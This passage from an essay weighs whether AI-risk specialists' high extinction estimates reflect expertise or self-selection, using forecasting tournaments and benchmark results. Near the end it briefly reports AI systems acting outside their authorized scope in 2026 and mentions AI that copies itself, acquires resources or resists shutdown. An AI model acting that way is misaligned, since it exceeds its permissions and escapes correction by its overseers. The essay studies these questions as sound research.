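Persuading newcomers also doesn't show that an argument is sound. Newcomers have few means of checking it, and their confidence in their own estimates rose more than any other group's. Suppose a sound case would persuade 60% of newcomers and an unsound one, presented as skillfully, would persuade 50%. One convert is then evidence of soundness with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and the ratios can't be multiplied across converts who all heard the same talk. A similar audience listening to a capable skeptic would have been a useful comparison. If the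 newcomers in that audience had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the natural conclusion would be that newcomers move toward the speaker's view, whichever view that is.

### Four months of argument

Specialists who know something that other people don't should be able to explain it, given enough time. Careful listeners should then move toward the specialists' estimates. If those estimates depend more on the outlook that brought the specialists into the field, explaining the arguments should have less effect.

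In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of Karger's extinction figures quoted earlier, 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters exchanged reasons from June to October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated other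 people's long-range forecasts.

The failure to converge, like Field's experiment, is some evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments. But expertise can be hard to put into words, and the format may have made it harder. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant doubted that slow comment threads suited such complicated topics. Another person wondered whether dividing people into experts and superforecasters had made both sides more stubborn.

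According to the same announcement, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing how AI systems work is no reason to expect a nuclear war. A general sense that civilization is fragile would raise all three estimates, and it could also lead someone to choose a career in reducing one of these dangers. As with the philosophers' views on capital punishment, the correlation suggests that something besides the field's own arguments influences people's opinions.

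AI experts may not be unusual in how far they differ from superforecasters. According to figures quoted by a commenter, nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For extinction from AI, experts gave 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, though the gap in percentage points is much larger. Expertise and self-selection can both explain the similar ratios, since specialists in any danger know more about it than other people and probably worried about it more to begin with.

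The organizers had also recruited people willing to spend months debating existential risk. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, their call for volunteers on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked applicants about their views on the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and proposed giving everyone a personality test and adding a third group of academics from unrelated fields, who would have to commit the same amount of time as the other participants.

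### A second attempt with fewer people

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which involved 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

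The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks the skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, so the debate itself may have had even less effect than these changes in the estimates.

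Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement and found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides hadn't properly understood each other. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Members of opposing sides met in pairs for video calls every two weeks and summarized each other's views. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

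Different expectations about the years up to 2030 didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

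This is partly because a consistent person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate has to expect that most news will hardly change it.

Long-run expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). They also roughly agreed about the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low in that period at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They differed mainly over timing. The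 concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, beyond their views on AI. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did.

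Self-selection was not one of the four explanations, and the project could hardly have tested it, since the researchers had chosen participants for their views. But people differed in how far they trusted long arguments, which fits the earlier suggestion that the field attracts people who find such arguments convincing. This difference would be evidence of self-selection only if it existed before they began their careers, because years of working with theoretical arguments could also teach a person to trust them.

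How the two camps were selected also limits what we can learn from the 80 hours. The skeptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1%. They were the people the arguments were least likely to persuade, while the newcomers at Harvard had come to hear them. We can't infer from either result how an ordinary AI researcher would respond to 80 hours of reading and discussion.

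One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people assume that when someone they trust changes position, important new information has appeared. That assumption is sensible, but it means opinions within each group aren't independent, and a few influential people could move many others.

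### Whose forecasts came true

If specialists understand AI better than other people, they should be better at predicting what it will do. Self-selection would fill a field with people who expect a lot from it, whether or not they turn out to be right.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks, three of them tests for language models and the fourth the International Mathematical Olympiad:

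| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four questions aren't independent, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all of them. If they were independent, the likelihood ratio in favor of the experts would be about 65, the product of the four ratios between the columns. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is about 2.5 (24.6/9.7), which modestly favors the experts.

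The results on climate technology further weaken the evidence for expertise. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was about twice as large. In both areas, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology. We would expect this pattern if people tend to enter fields whose technology they are optimistic about. It doesn't rule out real expertise on AI, but four related successes aren't enough to distinguish expertise from optimism.

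The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

### From benchmarks to extinction

Even if people worried about AI risk clearly forecast AI progress more accurately than skeptics, that would support only part of the case for extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main disagreements among their participants: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Benchmark scores provide evidence about the first but almost none about the other three.

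The first point still matters a good deal, because much of the skeptics' reassurance about this century comes from expecting slow change. When superforecasters in the tournament assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, to about 1%. So faster progress than they expected is a reason for them to raise their estimates. But 1% is a third of the AI experts' 3%, so the two groups would still disagree about the risk even if they agreed about speed.

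The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks therefore don't by themselves show that their views on extinction are more accurate too.

With only 38 questions and small differences in skill among the participants, a real link could have gone undetected. More questions will resolve in 2030, but forecasts of existential risk will still be hard to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as one with slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for the outcomes that matter. For example, each year that passes without extinction is consistent with both a forecast that gives extinction a 25% chance and one that gives it 0.1%.

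Misbehavior by AI systems may be a better proxy than benchmark scores because it is closer to what the two sides disagree about. In 2026, AI systems acted outside their authorized scope on several occasions. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration came closer to forecasting this than the skeptics did. They had argued that instrumental convergence, including the pursuit of resources, was likely, while the skeptics thought there was too little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people.

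But an agent can exceed its permissions without wanting to harm anyone, so the incidents don't directly contradict the skeptics. The closest forecasting question was about a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, which is harder than leaving a test environment. Neither group can count these events as a correct forecast, though the events fit the concerned group's general view better.

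The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they expected to respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would therefore be an easy test. If the skeptics raised theirs substantially, their earlier position would look like a reasonable demand for evidence. If their estimates hardly changed, the result would be harder to interpret because, as Rosenberg and colleagues warn, people may interpret events in light of what they already expect. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is very unlikely will tend to assume that an AI system reported to have resisted shutdown did so only in a technical sense. The two sides would need to agree in advance on which incidents should count, and by how much.

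### A more decisive study

To measure self-selection, researchers would have to record people's views before they enter the field. They could begin by asking first-year computer science students at several universities how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They should also ask about other dangers and how far the students trust long theoretical arguments, to see whether these attitudes predict who later takes up AI risk research.

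The researchers would then offer the students places on paid courses, assigned at random. One group would study AI risk with teachers who think the risk is high. A second would study the same reading list with well-informed skeptics, and a third would study something unrelated. The third group is necessary because events can change everyone's views during a study, as the public reaction to AI did in 2023.

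| Result | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| Both AI risk courses move estimates in the same direction | The readings persuade people |
| Each group moves toward its teachers' view | The teachers persuade people |
| The courses change little, but students who were already worried enter the field | Self-selection |
| People's estimates fall before they leave the field | Attrition |

More than one of these could happen, so the study would have to measure the size of each. Two groups of equal size would each need roughly 16 × (*σ*/*δ*)² people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of their estimates and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If *σ* is 25 percentage points and *δ* is 5, each group needs about 400 students. The analysis would have to include everyone offered a place, even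 those who never came to class, because if the course drove skeptics away, leaving them out would make it look as if the course had convinced its students.

Three groups of 400 would be enough to measure the courses' effects, but probably not to study who enters the field. If 2% of the students eventually worked on AI risk, that would be only 24 people. Researchers could run a second study at AI safety fellowships that have more qualified applicants than places, admitting those applicants by lottery. The applicants would already have selected themselves, so this study couldn't measure the first stage of entry, but it could measure how much training and colleagues change the views of people who want to join.

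Both studies would need to follow people for perhaps ten years, whatever jobs they took. Keeping in touch with those who leave AI risk work matters most, since surveys like Rose's include so few of them. Their yearly estimates would help show why they left.

With these results, outsiders would no longer have to guess the probability of self-selection, as they did in the earlier Bayesian example, though they still wouldn't know whether the arguments are right. Fellowships could start now by asking every applicant to estimate the risk from AI, then asking all of them again a few years later, including those they rejected.
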